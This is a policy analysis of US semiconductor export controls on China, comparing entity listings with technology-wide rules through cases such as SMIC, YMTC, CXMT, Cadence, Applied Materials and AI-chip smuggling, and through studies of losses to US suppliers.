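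CSIS puts more weight on the wording. Applicants could truthfully tell officials that a tool was not "uniquely required" for 10 nanometres, and reviewers, who had to follow the text, often approved the sale. The facility rule had a different weakness. For many tools, it depended on what the seller knew. SMIC could order a tool for a 28-nanometre plant, and the seller could do little to check where it ended up.

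Fuller's account does not fit the timing of SMIC's breakthrough. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips three months before the facility rule, so licences from 2023 cannot explain how it first made them, though they could help explain how it expanded production enough to supply a phone. The surge in tool sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because company totals do not show which Chinese customers bought the tools or whether they needed licences.

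But the design of the rules does not fully explain SMIC's progress either. Under case-by-case review, officials could refuse a tool that was useful for several chip generations. Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 officials refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced facilities, more than a year before the facility rule. If so, officials could have been stricter from the start, and SMIC had about eight months after its listing to buy equipment while they interpreted the rules leniently.

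The two explanations call for different remedies. Stricter licence review would not have stopped an American company from shipping a machine from Malaysia when it needed no licence, and a broader rule would have achieved little if officials had kept approving applications. The number of SMIC's tools that arrived by each route is not public.

Later revisions to the controls give only a partial test. In October 2023 BIS changed some of its equipment standards from tools "capable of" advanced production to tools "designed for" it, which Fuller thought would let more tools through. But it tightened the lithography standard, which is based on how precisely a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next. The Dutch controls covered immersion machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres, while the American version covered those accurate to 2.4 nanometres, including an older ASML model that the Dutch rule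 left out. Fuller expected strict enforcement to push SMIC back to 14 nanometres eventually. Three years later SMIC is making new AI processors, but China kept importing immersion machines at a high rate, so his prediction about strict enforcement remains untested.

### YMTC and CXMT

YMTC and CXMT, the two memory makers, are a closer comparison. Triolo thought BIS had set the facility rule's thresholds with SMIC, YMTC and CXMT in mind, since all three already made chips at or beyond them. American toolmakers withdrew support staff from all three within days. Two months later BIS listed YMTC but not CXMT, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what a listing adds for a company already subject to the facility rule.

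The US government officially listed YMTC because it feared the company could divert American goods to Huawei and to Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, not because of YMTC's own technology, according to TRT World's *US blacklists China's major chipmakers in latest crackdown*. YMTC moved to the Entity List from the Unverified List, which covers companies that US officials have been unable to check.

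BIS had not listed CXMT by late November 2026. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but the administration held it back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*. The delay was continuing on 12 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. That day, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to deny CXMT access to American technology, as Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026) reported. Later that month, BIS listed Megaspeed and other firms, but not CXMT, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

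The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies with alleged military ties, which has caused some confusion. It does not require American suppliers to obtain export licences. CXMT was added in January 2025, left off a version that appeared briefly in February 2026, and listed again in June. UNN's *China's CXMT is suing the Pentagon over its inclusion on the “blacklist”* reports that the company has sued to be removed.

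#### What happened to the two companies

YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer memory chip after the controls, though CSIS thought this might be temporary. The company kept running for much longer than one industry executive had predicted. The executive had told Triolo that a company like YMTC could last at most three months without updates from its toolmakers. By autumn 2023, according to press reports cited by CSIS, YMTC was confident enough to restart advanced production with state subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it already owned and improving Chinese ones. In December 2026, VietTimes described its plans for advanced memory as at risk from the MATCH Act, so the company was evidently still pursuing them.

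CXMT kept buying American tools. In December 2024, Patel described it as China's largest buyer of equipment and Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer. A CXMT subsidiary was also about a year from producing high-bandwidth memory, while the United States was stopping Chinese companies from buying most such memory abroad. UNN now calls CXMT the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and VietTimes reports that it began mass production of fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026 without EUV machines. "Fifth-generation" probably refers to the fifth version of the industry's 10-nanometre class, which would put CXMT well past the 18-nanometre threshold set in 2022.

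#### How a listing could add to the facility rule

On paper, YMTC's Entity Listing added little at its advanced plants, which already faced a presumption of denial under the facility rule. But Fuller found that the Commerce Department was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or CXMT, and thought the listing was the most likely reason.

CXMT's purchases suggest how a chipmaker could avoid a technology-wide rule by relabelling its process. According to Patel, CXMT relabelled its 17-nanometre process as 18.5 nanometres, which moved it to the permitted side of the DRAM threshold. A seller who relied on the label would conclude that it needed no licence, but an Entity Listing would have required one whatever CXMT called its process. BIS addressed this case when it reworked the DRAM test in December 2024.

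Listing a company also helps officials who review licences. In Allen's example, a lawyer swears that a client makes no advanced chips, and the reviewer has grounds to disregard the claim if the client is on the Entity List. Allen also thought naming companies made American expectations clearer to Dutch and Japanese officials, who were less able to investigate how a buyer used its machines. Selling to fabs engaged in advanced production was already illegal, so he took BIS's addition of many companies in December 2024 as an admission that the end-use controls had not worked well enough alone.

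SMIC was also on the Entity List, but its licence restrictions were narrow and allowed most of the tools that a blanket presumption of denial would have blocked. So if the listing made the difference for YMTC, its strict terms probably mattered as much as being listed at all.

#### Why the comparison is rough

YMTC and CXMT need different machines. YMTC makes NAND, and increasing its storage means stacking more layers, which takes a great deal of etching and deposition but can be done with older lithography machines. CXMT makes DRAM, which depends more on printing finer patterns. According to Fuller's figures, Lam Research and Applied Materials supplied about 57% of YMTC's etching equipment by value in 2021, and Chinese companies supplied about 21%. Any American restriction would therefore have hurt YMTC badly, while CXMT's hardest problem is lithography, a market that ASML dominates and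 in which no American company sells a rival machine. CXMT still bought a lot from Applied Materials, so this explains only part of the difference between the two companies.

YMTC had also begun preparing long before it was listed. Since 2019, more than 800 of its staff had been working full time to remove American suppliers, and it had begun buying parts directly from the foreign companies that supplied American toolmakers. These efforts would make a listing look weaker than it would be against an unprepared company. CXMT may have bought some of its American tools early in response to the threat of a listing, which the Commerce Department has considered since at least 2025. That could make a listing look stronger when the two companies are compared.

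Neither YMTC nor CXMT has had to rely on its sales alone. The Chinese government has put more than $100 billion into semiconductors, and without a breakdown by company it is impossible to tell whether YMTC recovered because the listing had little effect or because state money made up for the damage. Apple also dropped YMTC as a supplier in October 2022, two months before the listing, so a fall in YMTC's sales after December would partly reflect that loss. CXMT has benefited from a shortage that has sharply raised memory prices in 2026.

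BIS also did not choose between the two at random. If officials already distrusted YMTC because of its links to Huawei, they might have refused its licences even without listing it, and Fuller's contrast would then reflect that distrust as well as the effect of the listing.

If BIS publishes the listing that the committee approved, researchers could compare CXMT's purchases before and after it, since the company, product and facility rule would be the same in both periods. The baseline would have to predate the first press reports of the plan, because CXMT has had more than a year to stock up.

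## Evasion in enforcement records and market reports

Company histories and customs totals rarely show how a restricted machine or chip reached its user. Some of these routes become public when a seller settles with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or pleads guilty in court, and research groups have tried to estimate how much goes undetected. A listing works only if the seller recognises the listed buyer, which may have subsidiaries, partners and more than one name. A rule on a product mostly avoids that problem, but a designer can make a chip just under the limit, and a Chinese company can use chips that stay outside China.

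### Sophgo and Huawei

The case that probably involved the most chips is the least documented in public. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made the processor in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips. TSMC needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei because BIS had extended Huawei's listing to foreign-made chips in 2020. Reuters reported that the processor matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo, which was not then on the Entity List, denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS listed it in January 2025.

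CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, and that Huawei had received all of them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. At that rate, 2 million processors would be ten years' supply. Some of the processors would be faulty, and Huawei also needs memory to turn the rest into finished AI chips. The account of TSMC's production comes from press reports and unnamed officials, so it is less certain than a case in which a company has admitted the facts.

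The orders apparently got past the technology-wide chip rule as well. A factory that makes a bare processor to a customer's design relies partly on what the customer tells it about the finished chip. In January 2025 BIS responded by making factories presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The factory no longer has to guess who is behind its customer, but the ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains. A front company that hides its parent could therefore still use them.

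### Cadence and a university with a second name

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty over sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university that BIS had listed in February 2015. The department's case summary, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems Inc*, dates the conspiracy from the month of the listing to April 2021. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary supplied NUDT through the Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university, and through Phytium, an associated company.

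*American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M* (Bacic, 2025) puts the sales at $45.3 million. Cadence admitted in a parallel settlement that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred the technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes (BIS, 2025). BIS imposed a $95 million penalty, and *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* (Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues) gives a net total of $140.6 million across DOJ and BIS.

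BIS can list aliases in an entry only if it knows of them, and a seller who searches only for the official name will miss any others. A more complete entry might have alerted Cadence's head office, but it would not have stopped the employees in China, because they already knew who the customer was. The sales continued for about six years, so even a violation by a large American company with its own compliance staff can last a long time before it becomes public.

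### Sales to SMIC under its own name

Applied Materials broke the rules without disguising the buyer. In September 2020 the Commerce Department told the company in writing that certain exports required a licence. Between November 2020 and July 2022 the company nevertheless made 56 exports or attempted exports of ion implanters and related modules to SMIC subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and most of this period came after BIS listed SMIC in December 2020.

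Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest penalty in its history. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the company must also carry out two audits of its export compliance. BIS describes the exports as illegal, but this was a civil settlement of allegations, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). Unlike Cadence, Applied Materials did not plead guilty to a crime.

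The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. Considering the fine alone, a seller that earns 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would still expect to profit if it thought its chance of getting caught was below one in five. The unlawful sales equaled about 0.3% of the nearly $42 billion in sales to SMIC that US officials approved in six months of the same period.

A smaller case from January 2026 looks more like a mistake than deliberate evasion. The Shanghai subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, supplied SMIC's Beijing operation with about $2.8 million of flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar equipment. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the subsidiary knew that SMIC was the end user but did not realise that a transfer within China could need a US licence. Exyte itself reported the transfers to BIS and still paid $1.5 million.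 An export-control lawyer told Kharon that some recent violations resulted from ignorance of the law. Such sales still supply a listed company unlawfully, but they are poor evidence of how hard that company tries to evade its listing.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to close the gap for unlisted subsidiaries with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covers any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. The stakes of different listed owners are added together, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough, as The National Law Review explains. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of one firm and that firm owns half of another, both are covered, although the listed company's indirect stake in the second is only a quarter.

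An affiliate with several listed owners faces the strictest terms among them, even if the owner subject to those terms holds a smaller stake. It also inherits any special rule on foreign-made goods, according to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026). This would matter greatly for Huawei's subsidiaries because of the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips.

Nobody seems to have published an official count of the companies the rule would cover. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would save about 245 licence applications, Thomson Reuters reported. That cannot be a count of companies, since one application for each of the 131 Huawei subsidiaries that The Wire China identified would make up more than half of it. The estimate may be this low because BIS expects most sellers to give up affected customers rather than apply, or expects most affiliates to buy little that US rules cover. If the roughly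 3,400 parties on the Entity List had an average of five majority-owned subsidiaries each, the rule would add about 17,000 companies, but the true average is unknown.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth minerals. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. The rule therefore has no effect in December 2026, but its requirements will return automatically unless BIS acts again. The reach of thousands of listings now depends on trade negotiations as well as on the risk that the affiliates pose.

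Even if it had been in force, the rule would probably not have prevented any of the sales described above. The Central South CAD Center was the listed university under another name, Applied Materials and Exyte supplied SMIC's own operations, and the public accounts do not describe Huawei as owning half of Sophgo. The rule is better suited to formal corporate groups, though a parent could still escape it by selling 51% of a subsidiary to a friendly investor.

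The Affiliates Rule would also cover only the companies that a listed company owns, not its parent. When BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that press reports identified as a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Apex's listing would therefore not extend to Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

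### Chips that fall just under the limit

Nvidia kept selling to China after October 2022 by slowing the connection between its chips. It sold a slowed version of the A100 as the A800, and a slowed version of the newer H100 as the H800. Chinese companies could do serious work with these chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

After BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. For a chip of its size, the revised controls began at a processing score of 2,400. The H20's published speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a score of 2,368, about 1% below the limit. BIS closed this gap too in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. The government has since licensed some trade above the old limits. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD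 chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House committee data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Actual deliveries may be much lower.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia lawfully delivered about one million AI chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Most were presumably H20s, because the H800 had needed a licence since October 2023. An H100 scores about 15,800 on processing power, so by that measure a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. But the H20 can move data from its memory faster than the H100, which often matters more for running a finished AI model than for training one. A threshold on processing power can therefore slow Chinese training substantially but have much less effect on the use of trained models.

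Whether these sales count as a failure depends on what officials meant to allow. A chip that falls far short of the limit is an ordinary permitted product. BIS evidently thought the A800 and H800 were too close to the chips it had banned, since the 2023 revision was partly meant to stop such designs. The sales before the revision and the later H20 sales were lawful, so enforcement records do not include them.

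### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Export controls can make smuggling more attractive by closing legal routes. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in his *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy the H800. By early 2024, according to his industry sources, large H100 smuggling operations were under way. Journalists at The Information, a technology news outlet, spoke that year to people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The timing is consistent with buyers turning to smugglers after BIS restricted the H800, but demand for AI chips was also rising quickly everywhere.

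Attempts to measure total AI chip smuggling have relied on known cases or customs data. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, extrapolates from known cases to all of 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, then allows for undetected smuggling. A separate analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Malaysia's and China's records of the same trade.

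| Estimate | Period | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 | Probabilistic model built on known cases |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Indictments and investigative reporting |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 | Documented cases plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |
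| Epoch AI, trade gap | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion of goods through Malaysia | Chinese import records against Malaysian export records |

The CNAS and Epoch AI medians are compatible because they cover different periods and Epoch AI counts computing power, so one newer chip can equal several H100s. Both ranges are very wide. Epoch AI's documented total equals about a quarter of the computing power China acquired by lawful purchase or domestic production, which implies that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in those ways. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of China's computing power at the median, 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

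The low end of Epoch AI's range is almost exactly the documented total, which leaves little room for error in the documents. But an indictment contains allegations, and a chip missing from a data centre in Southeast Asia may not have gone to China. If a fifth of the documented chips went elsewhere, the true figure could be below the published range. The upper end depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which no document can establish.

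CNAS (2025) estimates that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, and 1% to 30% of the capacity it acquired for running models, with a median of 6%. The share is plausibly lower for running models because the H20, which was lawful to sell to China, was a better substitute for smuggled chips in that use than in training.

The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is evidence that does not come from prosecutors or journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An importer has little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, which does not enforce US law, but an exporter in Malaysia may have reason to hide where they are going. At an illustrative price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the $3.2 billion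 gap would represent about 85,000 chips.

But lawful trade can produce the same gap. If a company ships Malaysian servers through Hong Kong, China may record them as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Customs classification errors could also contribute. The analysis finds only that the data are consistent with smuggling, and it covers a single route.

### Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

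A Chinese company can also use an advanced chip without importing it, by renting time on a computer in another country. In October 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

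BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS changed its position in November 2026 with its data-centre rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and now maintains that such arrangements have been unlawful since 2023, which lawyers dispute. Whether years of rentals count as evasion or lawful substitution depends on which side is right.

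The new rule applies only above a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, counted separately for each data centre or group of linked ones. A customer might therefore stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected providers. BIS also exempted systems that recommend products or videos, although a company could use the same chips to train other models. Enforcement will depend on what providers know about their customers' work. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

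Nobody has a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rent. That is the whole rental market, so it is only an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent. If they rented even a tenth of it, they would have had access to more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

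The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is renting out chips abroad or smuggling them into China. Malaysiakini's *Jensen back as Nvidia CEO* cites a New York Times report that the Singapore company bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. A US official who inspected a related data centre found unopened boxes of chips. Officials suspected that the chips were bound for China but had no conclusive evidence. Megaspeed's purchases reportedly continued until February 2026, although Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. If both are true, Megaspeed must have found other suppliers.

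If the chips went to China, they were smuggled, but if they stayed in the data centres, the question is whether the rentals were lawful. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

### Why the number of cases cannot rank the two instruments

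An enforcement record contains only the violations that somebody detected:

detected violations = actual violations × share detected

Suppose 100 companies break the terms of listings and 400 break a product rule. If officials detect 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, they will find 20 cases in each, even though four times as many companies broke the product rule. If the detection rates were reversed, they would find 5 listing cases and 80 product cases, which would exaggerate the difference. Nobody knows the actual rates, so case counts could either understate or exaggerate the difference in violations.

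The rates are unlikely to be equal. A large American toolmaker keeps invoices, employs compliance staff and can pay a fine. Exyte's case became public because the company reported itself, which a smuggler has no reason to do. Allen describes smugglers who passed off other servers as the ones inspectors had come to check. Settlements therefore tend to overrepresent established firms that sold to listed buyers.

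Enforcement delays also affect which cases are public. Cadence's plea came more than four years after its last sale, and Applied Materials settled more than three and a half years after its last shipment. Both cases concern conduct that ended before October 2022. With similar delays, settlements over sales that broke the October 2023 revision would not begin to appear until 2027. Criminal cases against smugglers can move faster, which may explain why much of the public evidence about the chip rules comes from indictments.

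Officials also find more violations where they look harder. AI chips are a natural target because they are expensive, have serial numbers and come mostly from one company. A listing can cover every item subject to US rules, even a flowmeter, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of this reaches listed companies unlawfully. Smuggling may look like a problem of product rules partly because chips are easier to count. The size of each case matters too. If the officials who spoke to CSIS are right, the Sophgo orders alone involved more processors than CNAS's median estimate of smuggled chips for 2024, though the two figures count chips of different power.

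Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research, could help estimate how many smuggling networks go undetected. Suppose journalists identify 20 networks, prosecutors identify 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The journalists have found half of the prosecutors' networks. If they also found half of all networks, there are about 40 in total, of which 15 are undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the two groups work independently, but prosecutors read the news and journalists follow indictments. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, so the method would underestimate the total. It would also miss the H20 chips, the purchases by unlisted subsidiaries and the lawful rentals, because none of these involved breaking a rule.

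## What US suppliers lost under each approach

An American seller that obeys a control loses the sale even if the Chinese buyer finds a way round it. These losses matter because the controls are meant to protect a technological lead that depends on research the same companies fund. Under an entity listing, a supplier can still sell to the listed firm's rivals in China, but under a technology-wide rule it has to sell the restricted product elsewhere, redesign it or apply for licences. Technology-wide rules should therefore cost suppliers more, but most of the careful evidence on supplier losses concerns listings.

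### Share prices after a customer's listing

According to Bai and Li's *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, a 2021 study by Allen (not Gregory Allen of CSIS) found that when the US sanctioned Chinese technology companies, the risk-adjusted share returns of their American suppliers fell by 2.2%.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers many more listings. The team, which includes economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, collected the Chinese additions to the Entity List and two other BIS lists, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List. That gave 732 organisations, but FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supply links, showed American suppliers for only 92 of them. The share-price sample has 156 suppliers and 250 events from 2010 to 2022. There are more events than suppliers because a supplier can have several listed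 customers and BIS often adds a group's subsidiaries later. The team revised the paper in February 2025, and in January 2026 EconPapers still listed it only as a staff report.

The study predicted each share's return from the movement of the whole market, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap between cheap and expensive ones. It estimated how strongly each share follows these patterns from trading 150 to 50 days before the listing.

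In the 20 days after a listing, US suppliers' shares returned a cumulative 2.5% less than predicted on average, with most of the shortfall in the first few days. The shares did not fall significantly in the ten days before, so investors seem not to have expected most listings. Leaving out the milder Unverified List made little difference.

Reactions varied widely, and the shares gained 2.4% or more in a quarter of the events. If the 250 events were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be roughly −3.8% to −1.2%. They are not fully independent, because one listing can affect several suppliers on the same day, so the real uncertainty is larger.

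Crosignani and colleagues get their headline loss of $130 billion by multiplying an average loss of $857 million by 156 suppliers. If $857 million represents a 2.5% fall in share price, the average supplier's market value is about $34 billion, yet half of the affected suppliers' annual accounts show total assets below $1.9 billion. A few very large suppliers therefore account for most of the total, which depends on whether their shares fell as much as the other suppliers' did. For example, if nine suppliers worth $1 billion each fell by 2.75% and a tenth worth $300 billion fell by 0.25%, the average fall would be 2.5%. Applying that average to their combined value would give a loss of $7.7 billion, but the actual loss would be about $1 billion. The researchers do not explain how they converted the percentage into dollars, so the 2.5% is the safer figure to rely on.

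### Revenue, jobs and bank credit

To see whether the losses showed up in company accounts, the team compared affected suppliers with other US exporters to China in the same industry and size group. It followed them from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

| Outcome at affected suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8% |
| Employees | −7% |
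| Operating profit | −1.6 points as a share of assets, a quarter of its average (weakly significant) |
| Cash flow | −1.7 points as a share of assets, a fifth of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank term loans | −47% |

The loan figure comes from confidential Federal Reserve data on only 71 affected companies. Banks also charged these companies more and lent for shorter periods, but did not significantly cut their credit lines. Crosignani and colleagues infer from the steady capital spending that listings hurt short-term profits more than long-term prospects.

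The sample selection makes losses more likely to appear. The team dates each supplier's exposure from its customer's first listing, and keeps only suppliers whose shares fell more after that listing than after any later one involving the same customer. This rule excludes 17 of the 156 suppliers, for whom the first listing may have mattered little. The team reports similar but less precise results with them included.

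The number of customers also fell by more than the loss of Chinese buyers can easily explain. Chinese companies made up 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers, and the estimates imply that suppliers lost about two in five of them, or roughly 4% of all their customers. The estimated fall in total customers is 13%. The margin of error on that estimate extends almost to zero, so the true fall could well be 4%. If the true fall was larger, affected suppliers were also losing business outside China, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the listings, and those reasons may also explain some of the lost revenue.

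### Suppliers that drop unlisted customers

After BIS lists one of a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier is also more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS has not listed. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that such terminations rise by 50–75%. Affected suppliers also sign up fewer new Chinese customers. The paper and *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the team's summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, both report a fall of 60–68%, but the paper's coefficients imply a fall of 38–41%. The model is in logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.523 means a fall of 41%; 68% is the rise that +0.523 would imply.

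The retreat is gradual in absolute numbers. Across all years in the sample, the average affected supplier ended about 0.5 relationships a year with unlisted Chinese customers and began about 1.2 a year with Chinese customers. Relative to those averages, the estimates imply that a supplier lost one more unlisted customer every three or four years and gained one fewer Chinese customer every two years.

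The team suggests two motives. A listing may be a "wake-up call" that makes a supplier expect further controls. The supplier may also fear being held liable if an unlisted customer passes its goods to the listed one. Small American exporters seem to have behaved similarly after the 2007 military end-use rule, when they gave up sales that were still lawful.

A listing can become less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the sales it stops are of concern, when suppliers also drop customers that are not listed. Suppose a company sells 10 machines a year to each of ten Chinese customers, and BIS lists one of them over its military work. The listing stops 10 sales, all of concern, so its precision is 100%. If the company also drops two harmless customers, 30 sales stop and precision falls to 33%. But if one of those two was buying for the listed firm, 20 of the 30 lost sales were of concern,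 so precision is 67%, and 10 of those 20 were sales that the listing's text did not cover. The data do not show which kind of customer suppliers dropped.

Other features of the data make the retreat hard to measure. FactSet identifies relationships from company filings, websites, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that stops mentioning its Chinese customers after a listing would appear to have dropped them. For listings in 2019 and 2020, the three years that follow include the October 2022 rules, which affected chip and equipment companies more than the other electronics firms in the comparison group. Part of the apparent response to listings may therefore be a response to those rules.

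An unlisted customer that loses one American supplier can also lawfully buy from another. Because affected suppliers are compared with similar American exporters, a switch to an unaffected supplier widens the measured gap twice, by lowering one company's sales and raising the other's, although the country as a whole loses nothing. This could help explain why affected suppliers lost revenue while, in Hayakawa's trade data, total American equipment sales to China held steady after the SMIC listing.

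### How listed firms replaced their suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues also find that listed Chinese firms ended relationships with American suppliers about 70–76% more often than other Chinese firms did, and began relationships with new Chinese suppliers 49–60% more often. The listed firms' total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter. A listed firm with 15 suppliers, for example, would go from about five American and six Chinese suppliers to four American and eight or nine Chinese.

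These counts are evidence of substitution but do not measure leakage, because each link counts the same regardless of what the new supplier sells or how good its product is compared with the American one. The sample of listed firms is also small, with 211 firm-years.

Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that, from five days before a listing to five days after it, American suppliers' share prices fell while those of the listed firms' Chinese suppliers rose. The Chinese suppliers' profits later rose too. Liu, Ruan and Zheng describe their draft as very preliminary. Suppliers in allied countries also gained, with revenue 14–17% higher in the New York Fed paper's estimates. That gain seems too large to come from listed customers alone, because a customer that provided a tenth of a company's revenue would have to more than double its orders to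 raise the total by 14%.

People disagree about how much these replacements matter. In the CSIS debate *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed paper, argues that controls harm the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect, and that China's growing independence from American suppliers reduces US leverage. Navin Girishankar of CSIS and his colleague Matt Borman, the former BIS official who presented the 2007 rule, accept that controls reduce sales but think a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more. They worry more that foreign suppliers will fill the gap and help China reach the frontier sooner, so they argue that allies must restrict their own sales too. Listed firms did turn to other suppliers, which worries both sides, but the evidence doesn't establish whether they would have done so anyway under China's self-sufficiency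 policy.

### Huawei's American suppliers

Bai and Li, of Texas A&M University, find no average loss of profitability among US companies that supplied Huawei. They compare 39 suppliers with 506 US competitors from 2015 to 2023. They measure profitability as return on assets (operating profit before depreciation divided by total assets), which averages about 6% in the sample.

One argument is that a partial restriction lets Huawei's existing suppliers choose whether to stay or leave, and lets companies that have never sold to Huawei choose whether to start. Leaving and entering are both costly to reverse, so a company may wait to see whether the rules tighten or loosen. An existing supplier with many other possible buyers loses little by leaving. A newcomer must be financially strong enough to pay the costs of entry and expect enough profit to justify them.

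The choices fit this account. Suppliers with more customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave, and newcomers with less debt were more likely to enter. Lobbying spending predicted neither choice. However, the test of who left uses only 30 companies, and the test of who entered includes ten newcomers.

| Group | Firms | Return on assets relative to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with Huawei | 15 | −1.2 points, not significant |
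| Left in 2021–23 | 14 | −0.5 points, not significant |
| Entered from 2020 | 10 | +4.5 points |
| All suppliers | 39 | −0.02 points, not significant |

The newcomers' advantage was 5.1 points in 2021 and 6.3 points in 2023. Bai and Li do not claim that supplying Huawei would raise any company's profits by that much, because the companies that entered were those that expected to do well from it. The gap is still surprisingly large. A company with $1 billion in assets would need an extra $45 million a year in operating profit to raise its return by 4.5 points. At a 30% margin, that would take $150 million a year in new sales to Huawei. The newcomers' revenue did not rise significantly more than their competitors', so some of the advantage may come from other business. With ten companies, a few that did well in the pandemic chip boom could account for much of the advantage.

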